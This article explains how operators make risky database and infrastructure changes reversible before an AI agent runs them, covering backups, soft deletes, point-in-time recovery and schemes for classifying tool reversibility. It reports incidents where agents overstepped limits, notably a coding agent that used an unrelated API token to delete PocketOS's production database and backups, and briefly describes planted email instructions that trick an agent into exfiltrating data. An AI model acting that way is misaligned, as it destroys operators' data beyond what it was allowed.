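# Making Risky Changes Reversible Before an Automated Tool Runs Them: Backups, Down Migrations and Staged Rollouts

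## What does it mean to make a risky change reversible in advance?

Making a change reversible in advance means preparing a way to restore the affected system before anyone runs the change, in case it turns out to be wrong. Database administrators and software engineers have done this for decades, mostly by keeping copies of data and old versions of programs. Many people now give the same work to an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task by calling tools such as shell commands, database queries or web services. The agent's operator (the person or company that runs it) can use the same methods as an administrator who types the commands by hand.

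Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicates and deleting customers who have been inactive for three years. The agent takes "inactive" to mean that the customer has not logged in to the website in that time. About 4,000 customers order by telephone and have never logged in. On Monday evening the agent deletes them with the other inactive customers in *production*, the live system that holds real data and serves real users. Overnight a scheduled job emails every deleted customer to say their account is closed. On Thursday a salesperson looks up an old client and finds no record.

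If nobody prepared a way to undo the deletion, the staff have to rebuild names and addresses from invoices and old emails. The negotiated discounts and ten years of notes about who pays late are lost, because they existed only in the deleted rows.

Now suppose the operator first spent a few minutes preparing. A script took a *snapshot* of the customer table, a record of its state at one moment, and stored it as a *backup*, a copy kept for restoring data after loss or corruption. The operator also switched on *soft delete*, so the database only marks rows as deleted and removes them after a waiting period, here 30 days. On Thursday afternoon someone cleared the mark on 4,000 rows, which restored the customers. The agent made the same mistake, but the damage was limited to a lost afternoon and 4,000 confusing emails.

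The wholesaler is invented, but similar unprepared changes have caused real losses. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Until the spring of 2026, the cloud host Railway had both a reversible and an irreversible way to delete a storage volume. Customers who deleted one through the web dashboard could recover it for 48 hours, but deletion through the programming interface, which scripts and agents use, was immediate and permanent. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this to a customer who had lost a database volume. Within weeks, the company extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced.

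The tidying might also include a *migration*, a script that changes the database's structure or contents, for example by dropping a column that looks unused. The *up migration* applies the change, and the *down migration* is meant to reverse it. The operator can also try the job first in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system, or use a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to a growing share of machines or users and checking the results at each step. Neither method undoes a change by itself, but both can leave less to undo. Had the agent deleted 50 customers and then waited a few days, a complaint from a telephone customer might have exposed the mistake before the other 3,950 were deleted.

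### Restoring data, rolling back code, compensating for an effect

People use "undo" for operations with different results. The strictest is *restoration*, which returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The wholesaler's customer table meets all three conditions, assuming nobody outside saw it between Monday and Thursday, but the emails fail the third.

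A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier version or state. For a code release, this usually means putting the previous version of the program back into service, which can be quick because that version still exists. But this doesn't correct data that the bad version wrote, so an operator has to plan for that separately. If a faulty release saves delivery addresses without house numbers, rolling it back prevents more bad addresses but doesn't repair the ones already saved.

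*Compensation* is a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database job into a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which the database applies completely or not at all. If the job cannot finish, compensating transactions amend the part that already ran. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop refunds the money or offers store credit, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to reverse those steps depends on the shop's policy. Compensation leaves the database consistent, but possibly different from what it would have been without the sale.

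The wholesaler's apology to its 4,000 customers is compensation in this sense. The original emails are an *external effect*, a consequence outside the systems the operator can restore. An action is *irreversible* when neither restoration nor acceptable compensation is possible. People can disagree about what is acceptable. An apology probably makes up for a mistaken notice of closure, but hardly for an email that sent one customer's prices to a competitor. Software that offers a single undo button for all these cases can mislead its users. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a recovery system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The system's rollback screen marks every effect that the system cannot compensate for automatically, to avoid an "illusion of complete reversibility".

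### Why the preparation has to come first

Some changes can be undone exactly without a record of the old data. If a script adds 5 to every customer's loyalty points, subtracting 5 restores them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is another action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. A script that sets every customer's points to zero has no such inverse, because a customer who had 12 points and one who had 900 end up with the same value. Deletion is the extreme case, since the result is the same whatever the row contained. Reversing changes like these requires a copy of the old data, and unless one happens to exist elsewhere, it has to be made before the action.

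Making a risky change reversible in advance means preparing a way to undo it before it runs. Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data without a backup as an irreversible action, but with a working backup, the rows deleted by the same command can be restored.

As Korth and colleagues describe, a database temporarily keeps old values in a recovery log so that it can cancel a transaction that fails midway. Once the transaction commits (becomes permanent), standard recovery can't cancel it, even if someone later finds that the decision behind it was wrong. The log can therefore give false comfort, because an agent's mistake is typically a valid command that completes normally, like the deletion of 4,000 customers.

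Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the difference on SQLite, a small and widely used database engine, using an off-the-shelf tool that lets agents write to a database. The tool committed each update before it returned, so a later ROLLBACK command had no open transaction to cancel. When the test program had saved the old values first, a reverse update restored the target in both of the databases they tried. Two small test databases are thin evidence about recovery in general, but they show that an undo command can fail once a change has been committed. Waghmare and Sufi's rule requires the operator's system to confirm that it has captured the old state before the call goes out. In their file-editing tests, the system withheld the edit when the capture was unavailable.

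### What the preparation is worth

A rough formula helps in deciding how much preparation a change deserves. Let *p* be the chance that the change is bad, *r* the chance that recovery works if it is, *L* the permanent loss if recovery fails, *c* the cost of recovering, and *k* the cost of preparing. Then

expected cost = *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *p*·*r*·*c* + *k*

The first term covers bad changes that go unrepaired, the second covers bad changes that someone repairs, and the third applies whether or not anything goes wrong. With no preparation, *r* and *k* are zero, so only *pL* remains.

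In this invented example, the change has a 1% chance of going wrong. If it does, the permanent loss would be $1,000,000 without a backup, while recovering from a backup would cost $10,000 in staff time and downtime. The backup itself costs $50.

| Preparation | Permanent loss | Recovery | Preparing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Backup with *r* = 50% | $5,000 | $50 | $50 | $5,100 |
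| Backup with *r* = 95% | $500 | $95 | $50 | $645 |

Almost all of the difference between the two backups comes from *r*. Raising it from 50% to 95% saves $4,455 on each change, about 90 times what the backup itself costs. An operator who has never restored from a backup does not know which row applies. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, compares this to a light bulb that has failed before anyone flicks the switch. Google's engineers report that routine tests have found empty backups and too few machines to load them, and they advise running the full recovery continuously and automatically.

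Preparation pays for itself when *p*·*r*·(*L* − *c*) is larger than *k*. With the invented figures and *r* at 95%, this is true as long as the agent gets more than about one change in 19,000 wrong. When the stakes are small, preparation can cost more than it saves. If the most the operator can lose is $1,000 and recovery costs $100, a $50 backup saves less than $9 on average, so skipping it is reasonable unless one backup covers many changes, as is common.

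The formula is crude in some ways that matter. It treats recovery as all or nothing, when a real restore may bring back 90% of the rows. It also gives only an average loss, and a company that a million-dollar loss would bankrupt should care about more than the average. Google's handbook makes a similar point that neglecting backups looks pragmatic because the danger is unlikely, but the impact can end a product or a company. Finally, *r* has to be the chance that recovery works *given that this change went wrong*. If the mistake that destroys the data can also destroy the backup, *r* is far lower than the backup's ordinary reliability.

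### Limiting access, asking first and using a better agent

The other common safeguards act on different parts of the formula. Limiting the agent's access mostly reduces *L*, because an agent that can write to only one table can't damage the others. It can also reduce *p* by preventing some mistakes. But the wholesaler's agent needed permission to delete customers to do its job, so any limit tight enough to prevent the mistake would also have prevented the task. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

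Asking a person to approve each action reduces *p*, if the person notices the bad ones. The best figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking users of its coding agent to approve each action by default. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor running the study replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were in a test environment, not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a real operator would be. Even so, a reviewer would have to catch several times as many dangerous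 commands before approval could replace a backup.

Those catch rates can be applied to the invented example, though only as a loose analogy, since the example's mistakes are subtler than planted dangerous commands. Human approval alone would lower the expected cost from $10,000 to $8,640, and the automated check alone would lower it to $1,100. The tested backup alone gives $645. Combining the check and the backup gives about $115, before counting the cost of the check. Their effects multiply because the check makes bad changes rarer and the backup makes each one less expensive.

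A more reliable agent also lowers *p*, and as agents improve this may become the largest gain, but it does nothing about a change that has already gone wrong. Zhai and colleagues note that a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email and a more capable model cannot reverse a settled payment. A snapshot also requires less foresight than a review. A snapshot of the customer table works even if nobody thought of telephone customers, whereas a reviewer has to recognise that "inactive" was the wrong test before approving the deletion.

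### What changes when an agent does the work

Automated tools differ from people most obviously in speed. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged case, at more than 460 files a second. Nobody is likely to interrupt a process that fast, whereas a clerk removing 4,000 customers by hand would probably come across a familiar name within the first hour and could stop. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, but an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. This is an observation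 from a hosting company (Railway), not a measurement, but it suggests also saving the existing state before the agent starts its own repairs.

Agents also take many more actions, so small chances of error add up. If each change has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad change in a hundred is 63%. Human attention does not grow to match. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found some human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The ratings came from Anthropic's own model, which could not tell whether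 some of the actions were simulated.

Delay is probably the difference that most damages a recovery plan. When an agent works through a list unattended, the first person to notice a mistake may be someone who needs the missing data days or months later. Google's engineers studied 19 of the company's data recovery efforts and found that the hardest ones involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. In the formula, *r* falls and *c* rises each day. Waiting periods also expire. If the wholesaler's soft delete had lasted 48 hours, the rows would have been gone by Thursday. Meanwhile, people keep working on the damaged system. By Thursday the database also holds three days of new orders, and loading Monday's snapshot over it would restore the deleted rows but lose those orders.

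## How can one tell beforehand whether an action can be undone?

An agent that reads a thousand records and deletes one needs a backup only for the deletion. To know what to back up, its operator has to work out in advance which actions can be undone and under what conditions. *Reversibility Classes*, which Waghmare and Sufi published in November 2026, is a scheme for sorting tool calls by these criteria.

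An action can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of what it changed, the agent has the authority to write that record back, and no outsider is involved. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An audit log may contain every value that a script overwrote, but the agent can't restore those values if its account can't write to the table. An agent with full write access can't restore values that nobody saved. And if a competitor has read a price list, neither a full record nor write access can undo that.

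The scheme only judges what happens when a call succeeds as requested. A tool that malfunctions could do more damage than its class suggests.

### Five classes

| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Committing a change in Git, a version-control program |
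| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which someone can drop again |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No restoration or compensation exists | Sending a message to outsiders |

Creating a table is R2 rather than R1 because dropping it can leave a small internal table behind, so the database is not exactly as it was, though this rarely matters. R3 also covers all changes to access rights, passwords or a system's availability, even those that are easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 therefore mixes two ideas.

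Many tools can do several things, so each tool gets a base class for the broadest effect it can have, and rules lower the class for particular inputs. For example, a tool that runs any database command starts at R4, and a rule can move a simple query to R0. The rule has to recognise a specific safe form rather than only check for dangerous words, because even a command that begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, can call a function that changes something. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

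Waghmare and Sufi checked 738 combinations of rules and inputs, and the software returned the expected class every time. Because they derived the expected classes from the same rules, this shows that the software applies its rules correctly but doesn't test whether the rules are right.

### What saving the old state can change

In this scheme, overwriting a private file without keeping a copy is R4. Saving the file first can move the same edit to R1, but only if the operator declares what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must also log where the copy is, and an edit without a confirmed copy goes back to R4.

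The classifier only checks that these steps happened. It doesn't make the copy and can't verify that the copy is complete. The lower class also applies only to the saved file. If saving a new version triggers a payment or changes another file, restoring the copy won't undo those effects.

A saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. If an agent posts the wholesaler's negotiated discounts on a public web page, someone can restore a saved version of the page within seconds, but a competitor who has already read the discounts still knows them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message later, and they allow no exception for a particular installation.

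Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is less clear about unintended disclosure. When a change to data also notifies people, the scheme classifies it by how recoverable the data is. The wholesaler's deletion of 4,000 customers could therefore count as R1, given a snapshot, even though it sent 4,000 emails. But the rule on saved copies excludes any automation that the change sets off, which suggests that the deletion is not R1. Waghmare and Sufi say that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Until then, an operator would do better to treat the email job as a separate R4 action, whatever class the deletion gets.

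### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Their registry contains 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. So 62% of the tools only read, but among the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible by default and only 15% are restorable. These are draft judgments, made with AI help. They also count available tools rather than how often agents use them, which is one reason they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible.

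Many tools carry safety hints from their developers. The protocol defines four yes-or-no flags for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches people or systems outside a closed domain. If a developer leaves out a flag, it defaults to the riskier value. None of the four flags indicates whether a call can be undone.

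To compare the hints with their own labels, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool became R4 if it had outside reach, R3 if it was destructive but had no outside reach, and R1 if it was neither. No combination of hints can produce R2. They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from their own label for 118 of them, about a quarter. In 85 of those cases, the hints gave the more cautious class.

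The hints usually err towards caution, but their errors in the other direction do more harm. If an operator requires approval from R2 upwards, 20 tools that would need approval under the registry would run without it under the hints. The registry rates ten of these R4, while the hints mark them as read-only. Another 41 tools would need approval under the hints but not under the registry, and 22 of these only read data, according to the registry. The registry is itself a draft, so it remains open which classification is right in each case.

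The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns developers not to rely on the flags for safety. A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete files with it. The project advises treating flags from an untrusted server as information at best, and using network controls or an isolated environment wherever the operator needs a guarantee. Many servers also ship without any flags.

The registry's labels have been reviewed once, by Sufi, one of the two authors, who went through 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The 51% match measures agreement between two sets of opinions, not accuracy, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. The two sets weren't independent, because an AI system had helped to draft the registry and Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of his 148 ratings.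 At least one proposal was plainly wrong, as it put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

Some of the mismatches come from different assumptions rather than mistakes. Reviewers who count every possible notification as a disclosure, or who assume that recovery might fail, will rate many tools higher than the registry does. The sample also had a much larger share of the rare classes than the full registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%.

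By class, Sufi kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He raised the other 30, half to R2 and half higher. Operators would most want to rely on R1, because the scheme's suggested policy lets an agent make an R1 change first and report it afterwards. On this evidence, they should probably test an R1 label before using it.

### Searching for a way back

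Another approach is to look for a specific way to undo each call before allowing it. Researchers have used this idea in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second controller to return a simulated robot to its starting position, and blocked any action after which that controller was predicted to fail. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead penalised an agent according to how many situations its action made unreachable, because a simple penalty for irreversibility is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

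Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply a similar idea to agents that call business tools. A person first writes down how each tool's effects relate to the other tools, using five relations:

- another tool exactly reverses the effect;
- the effect is reversible while some condition holds;
- another tool compensates for it at a cost;
- the action uses up something that nobody can replace;
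- the action has an effect outside the system.

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these relations and the current state of the database for a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the relation. A conditional inverse scores *w* if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores *w*(1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the share of value that the author expects to lose. The last two relations score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the change if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists.

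Suppose an agent is about to cancel a hotel booking that it could make again for a fee. With *w* = 0.95 and *ℓ* = 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the cancellation goes ahead. If a higher fee raises *ℓ* to 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the cancellation. If the plan also includes emailing a voucher to the guest, the score is 0 regardless of the fee.

Unlike a bare label, this gives a reason for every refusal. But the sequence is only a hypothesis, because POLAR never runs the undo or simulates the state the action would leave behind. Any mistake in the written relations carries over into the score, and if their author forgets to record an outside effect, POLAR can approve an irreversible call.

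Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six language models acting as the agent. They attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of them. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18, were for the four weaker agents in the airline tasks. In the shop tasks the score fell for five of the six agents, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. The tools POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the system, but customers may well have wanted them. An action can be hard to undo and still be the right one, so a guard that blocks everything irreversible will block a lot of legitimate work.

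The search may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline's relations contained none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The two results come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, but the most natural interpretation is that weak agents made many bad changes and that refusing nearly all changes helped about as much as searching for an undo. The task score doesn't measure prevented harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether POLAR made the agents safer. The result also depends on the threshold. In a separate log of airline decisions for which POLAR had found at least one candidate undo, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 raised the share that passed from 37% to 100%.

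### Counting the reversible tools

Zhai and colleagues assess a whole task before it starts. They sort actions into four groups: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Their "idempotent" actions change nothing, like R0. The name can mislead, because programmers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Deleting a row is idempotent in that sense, even though it destroys the row.

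From these groups they calculate a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of idempotent or reversible tools) / (number of tools available)

If the wholesaler's agent has ten tools, of which eight only read or make reversible edits, one sends email and one makes payments, the ratio ρ is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of *n* actions, on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* will be ones the agent can't freely undo, which is at least 20 in a run of 100.

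The inference only works if the agent uses its tools about equally often, which real agents don't. An agent takes one such action if it reads 99 records and sends one email, and 100 if it sends 100 emails. Adding ten reading tools that the agent never uses would raise the ratio to 0.9 without making anything safer. A $5 payment also counts the same as a $5 million one.

Zhai and colleagues tested the ratio in simulated tasks, such as planning an event or booking travel, in which the user changed the instructions partway through. Their method undoes the agent's work only as far back as the first step that conflicts with the new instructions. With the DeepSeek-V3 model as the agent, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

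The ratio predicted difficulty less well. The method's quality score was 3.70 when every tool was harmless or reversible, 3.06 at a ratio of 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came when the agent first had tools it could not exactly undo, and lowering the ratio further made little difference. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start also did worse at low ratios, falling from 3.89 to 3.36, so part of the decline was unrelated to undoing actions. The tools were simulated and already classified, so the experiment could not test whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

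The argument is stronger on the remedy. If the tools make an action hard to undo, the operator can make undoing easier by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job. Railway's extended recovery window helped every agent that deletes volumes through its API, without anyone having to improve the agents.

Published schemes also differ on how to classify sending an email, one of the most common actions. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient may have read the email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, rates external messages "hard to reverse", a step short of irreversible. All agree about what happens to the email but differ over whether a correction is good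 enough. That depends on the email's content, so an operator who adopts any of these schemes should check which kind of email its author had in mind.

### One action name, several outcomes

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much a tool's name reveals by typing drafts into web pages, closing the tab and trying to get the text back. They used three browsers and several kinds of page. This is what came back when they reopened the closed tab:

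| How the page handled the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full text | Full text | First edit |
| Plain text box, every edit saved in the browser | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page's address afresh, instead of reopening the tab, lost the unsaved text in all three browsers. In Chromium and Firefox, where restarts were also tested, text that the page had saved after every edit survived a restart with the same user profile, but not with a separate one. An agent that gets a new temporary profile for each session could therefore lose drafts that a person at an ordinary desktop would keep.

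Each result rests on two drafts, tested twice. Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its normal desktop windows and the other two browsers through automation software, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. They didn't test drafts that a website stores on its own servers. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute a general claim. The registry puts closing a tab in R3 and Sufi's review put it in R4, yet the full text came back at once in some cases, and neither recovery route returned anything in others.

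The inputs to a call can matter just as much. The browser search tool from the review is harmless unless someone gives it a file name for saving its results, because it could then overwrite an existing file. The state of the system matters too. Waghmare and Sufi found that the usual way to undo a Git commit, which they had labelled R1, did not fully restore the earlier state if a merge (combining two lines of work) was pending. Settings the agent never sees can also decide the outcome, such as the wholesaler's soft delete, which doesn't appear in the agent's command.

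A tool's risk can depend on the other tools in the same session. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool that searches a user's email, which by itself only reads. If the agent can also send messages to outsiders, an attacker can plant instructions in an email that trick the agent into sending out private data. A fixed flag on the search tool can't show this risk, and a working group on the protocol is considering whether to evaluate some flags while the agent runs.

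Triggered automation is probably the hardest of these to spot, because it appears in neither the tool's description nor the agent's command. Finding it requires knowing what else reads the data, such as nightly jobs, database triggers, and other companies' systems that copy every change. This knowledge also goes out of date. If the wholesaler had classified its delete command in March and a colleague had added the account-closure emails in April, the label would have been wrong from the first night the job ran, even though the tool and the agent had not changed.

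## What must a backup withstand to protect against an automated tool?

An operator can't always tell in advance which of an agent's actions will be reversible, so the backup has to work even after an action that nobody predicted. Administrators developed most backup methods to protect against disk failures and fires. An agent with valid credentials, however, may be able to delete both the data and the backup with one command. In two well-documented cases from 2026, the owner found the backups missing along with the database.

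To be useful after such a mistake, a backup has to be stored where deleting the original won't delete it, behind credentials that the agent doesn't have. Nobody should be able to alter it for as long as it might be needed. Before a risky change runs, the operator also has to confirm that the backup exists and test that it loads.

### Full copies, snapshots and change logs

The simplest backup is a full copy. It can be a *logical dump*, which contains the tables and rows in a form that another database can load, or a *physical copy* of the files that store them. A dump usually takes longer to load because the database has to rebuild its indexes, but an administrator can extract a single table from it. That would suit the wholesaler, which lost 4,000 rows from one table. Restoring a physical copy normally brings back the whole server.

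A snapshot avoids copying everything. Storage systems divide data into blocks, and a snapshot is in effect a list of the blocks in use at one moment. When a program later changes a block, the system writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old one in place. Railway therefore charges only for the data unique to each snapshot. If 1% of a 2 TB database changes each day, seven daily full copies take up 14 TB, whereas seven daily snapshots add only about 0.14 TB. But a snapshot shares unchanged blocks with the live data, so if the storage that holds them is lost, the snapshot is lost too, unless the system has also copied it somewhere else.

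Both methods leave gaps between one copy and the next. *Point-in-time recovery* fills them by using the change log, in which databases such as PostgreSQL record each change before applying it to the main files. It works like this:

1. The hosting service makes a physical copy of the database from time to time, known as a base backup.
2. Between base backups, the database sends each finished piece of its change log to separate storage.
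3. After a mistake, the administrator chooses a moment just before it, and the service loads the last base backup from before that moment.
4. The restored database replays the log up to the chosen moment and stops.

Heroku, another hosting company, keeps the base backups and the log on external storage. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a similar arrangement for PostgreSQL, with the log going to a storage bucket. This works only if the log is complete. Under the plan in Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL*, the database keeps running if archiving fails, and the customer sees a gap in coverage. That is sensible for a live service, but nobody can restore the database to a moment inside the gap.

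A *replica* is a second live database that repeats every change to the first, usually within seconds. If an agent deletes 4,000 customer records, the replica deletes them too. It therefore can't replace a backup, though people sometimes count it as one because it keeps a service running when a server breaks. Some administrators deliberately delay a replica by an hour, which helps only if someone notices the mistake within that hour.

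### How a soft delete works

A soft delete postpones the destruction of the original data rather than making a copy. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway does this for storage volumes. When a customer deletes a volume, a background job marks it with a deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels, the job clears the mark and restores the volume; otherwise, a second job destroys the data on disk. An error in the job also clears the mark, which leaves the data in place.

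However, the same code deletes the volume immediately if a request lacks either a record of who made it or the setting that asks for a delay. A soft delete protects only against deletions that go through it, and an agent may well find a way to delete data that the designers didn't anticipate.

A 48-hour window that opens at 17:00 on a Friday also closes before anyone is back in the office. The marked data still takes up space, so an agent told to free disk space might purge it early if its permissions allow.

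### Lost writes, restore time and retention

Suppose a company copies its database every night at 02:00 and an agent deletes it at 17:00. Restoring the last copy loses 15 hours of writes. If mistakes are equally likely at any hour, daily copies mean an average loss of 12 hours and a worst case of almost 24. Hourly copies cut the average to 30 minutes. With a complete change log, the loss can be a few seconds, provided the administrator knows exactly when the bad command ran.

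Restoring a backup also takes time. Restoring 2 TB takes about 2.8 hours at 200 MB per second and about 11 hours at 50 MB per second. Working out what happened and replaying a change log add to this, so a company with a perfect change log may lose no data and still be offline for most of a day.

Retention, or how long the operator keeps each copy, matters most when damage takes time to notice. If a faulty script corrupts prices and nobody notices for ten days, a company that keeps daily copies for seven days has only corrupted copies left. A seven-day change log would not reach back far enough either. Neither would have been enough for Google's hardest recoveries, where the damage surfaced after weeks or months.

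Keeping every daily copy for months is expensive, so services usually thin them out. Railway's *Backups* offers daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. For a customer who switches on all three schedules, the newest clean copy depends on how quickly someone finds the damage:

| Damage found after | Newest clean copy | Made at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Daily | 1 day before the damage |
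| 10 days | Weekly | 7 days before the damage |
| 40 days | Monthly | 30 days before the damage |
| 100 days | None | |

So staff could still recover the damaged prices after ten days, but possibly from a copy that was already a week old when the script ran. They would probably want to restore only the prices, to keep everything else written since that copy was made.

All of these figures assume that the agent's mistake leaves the backup alone.

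### PocketOS

A coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

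The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, which a program uses in place of a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the delete command and the identification number of the volume, which held the production database.

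The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but Live Science points out that a model can produce such a confession without understanding what it did.

Railway offered narrower tokens that work only within one workspace, project or environment. A token for the staging environment would probably have failed on a production volume. The token used here covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also wanted tokens that limit which actions a program can take, so that a key for managing domains could never delete a database.

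The request went to an older endpoint (an address that accepts commands from programs), which lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay. Railway also stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

He restored it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the separate payment service was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

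The data was restored on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that it was back within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Early reports had treated the loss as permanent, and the OECD entry on the incident still records "significant data loss".

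Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case a data centre fails, whether or not customers have set up their own. The deletion also cascaded to the customer's own backups, which made them look unavailable on the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy the company restored. When Railway extended the 48-hour window to the older endpoint, it applied the same delay to the backups.

PocketOS got its data back, but from a copy that Crane couldn't see or restore himself and had no reason to expect. On 14 April, ten days before the deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, asked Railway about a database holding three months of data. The company's support bot replied that there were no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups that customers configure. The bot may have been wrong, but an operator estimating the chance of recovery should still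 leave out copies that only the provider can reach, unless the contract promises them.

### A dropped schema and a wiped volume

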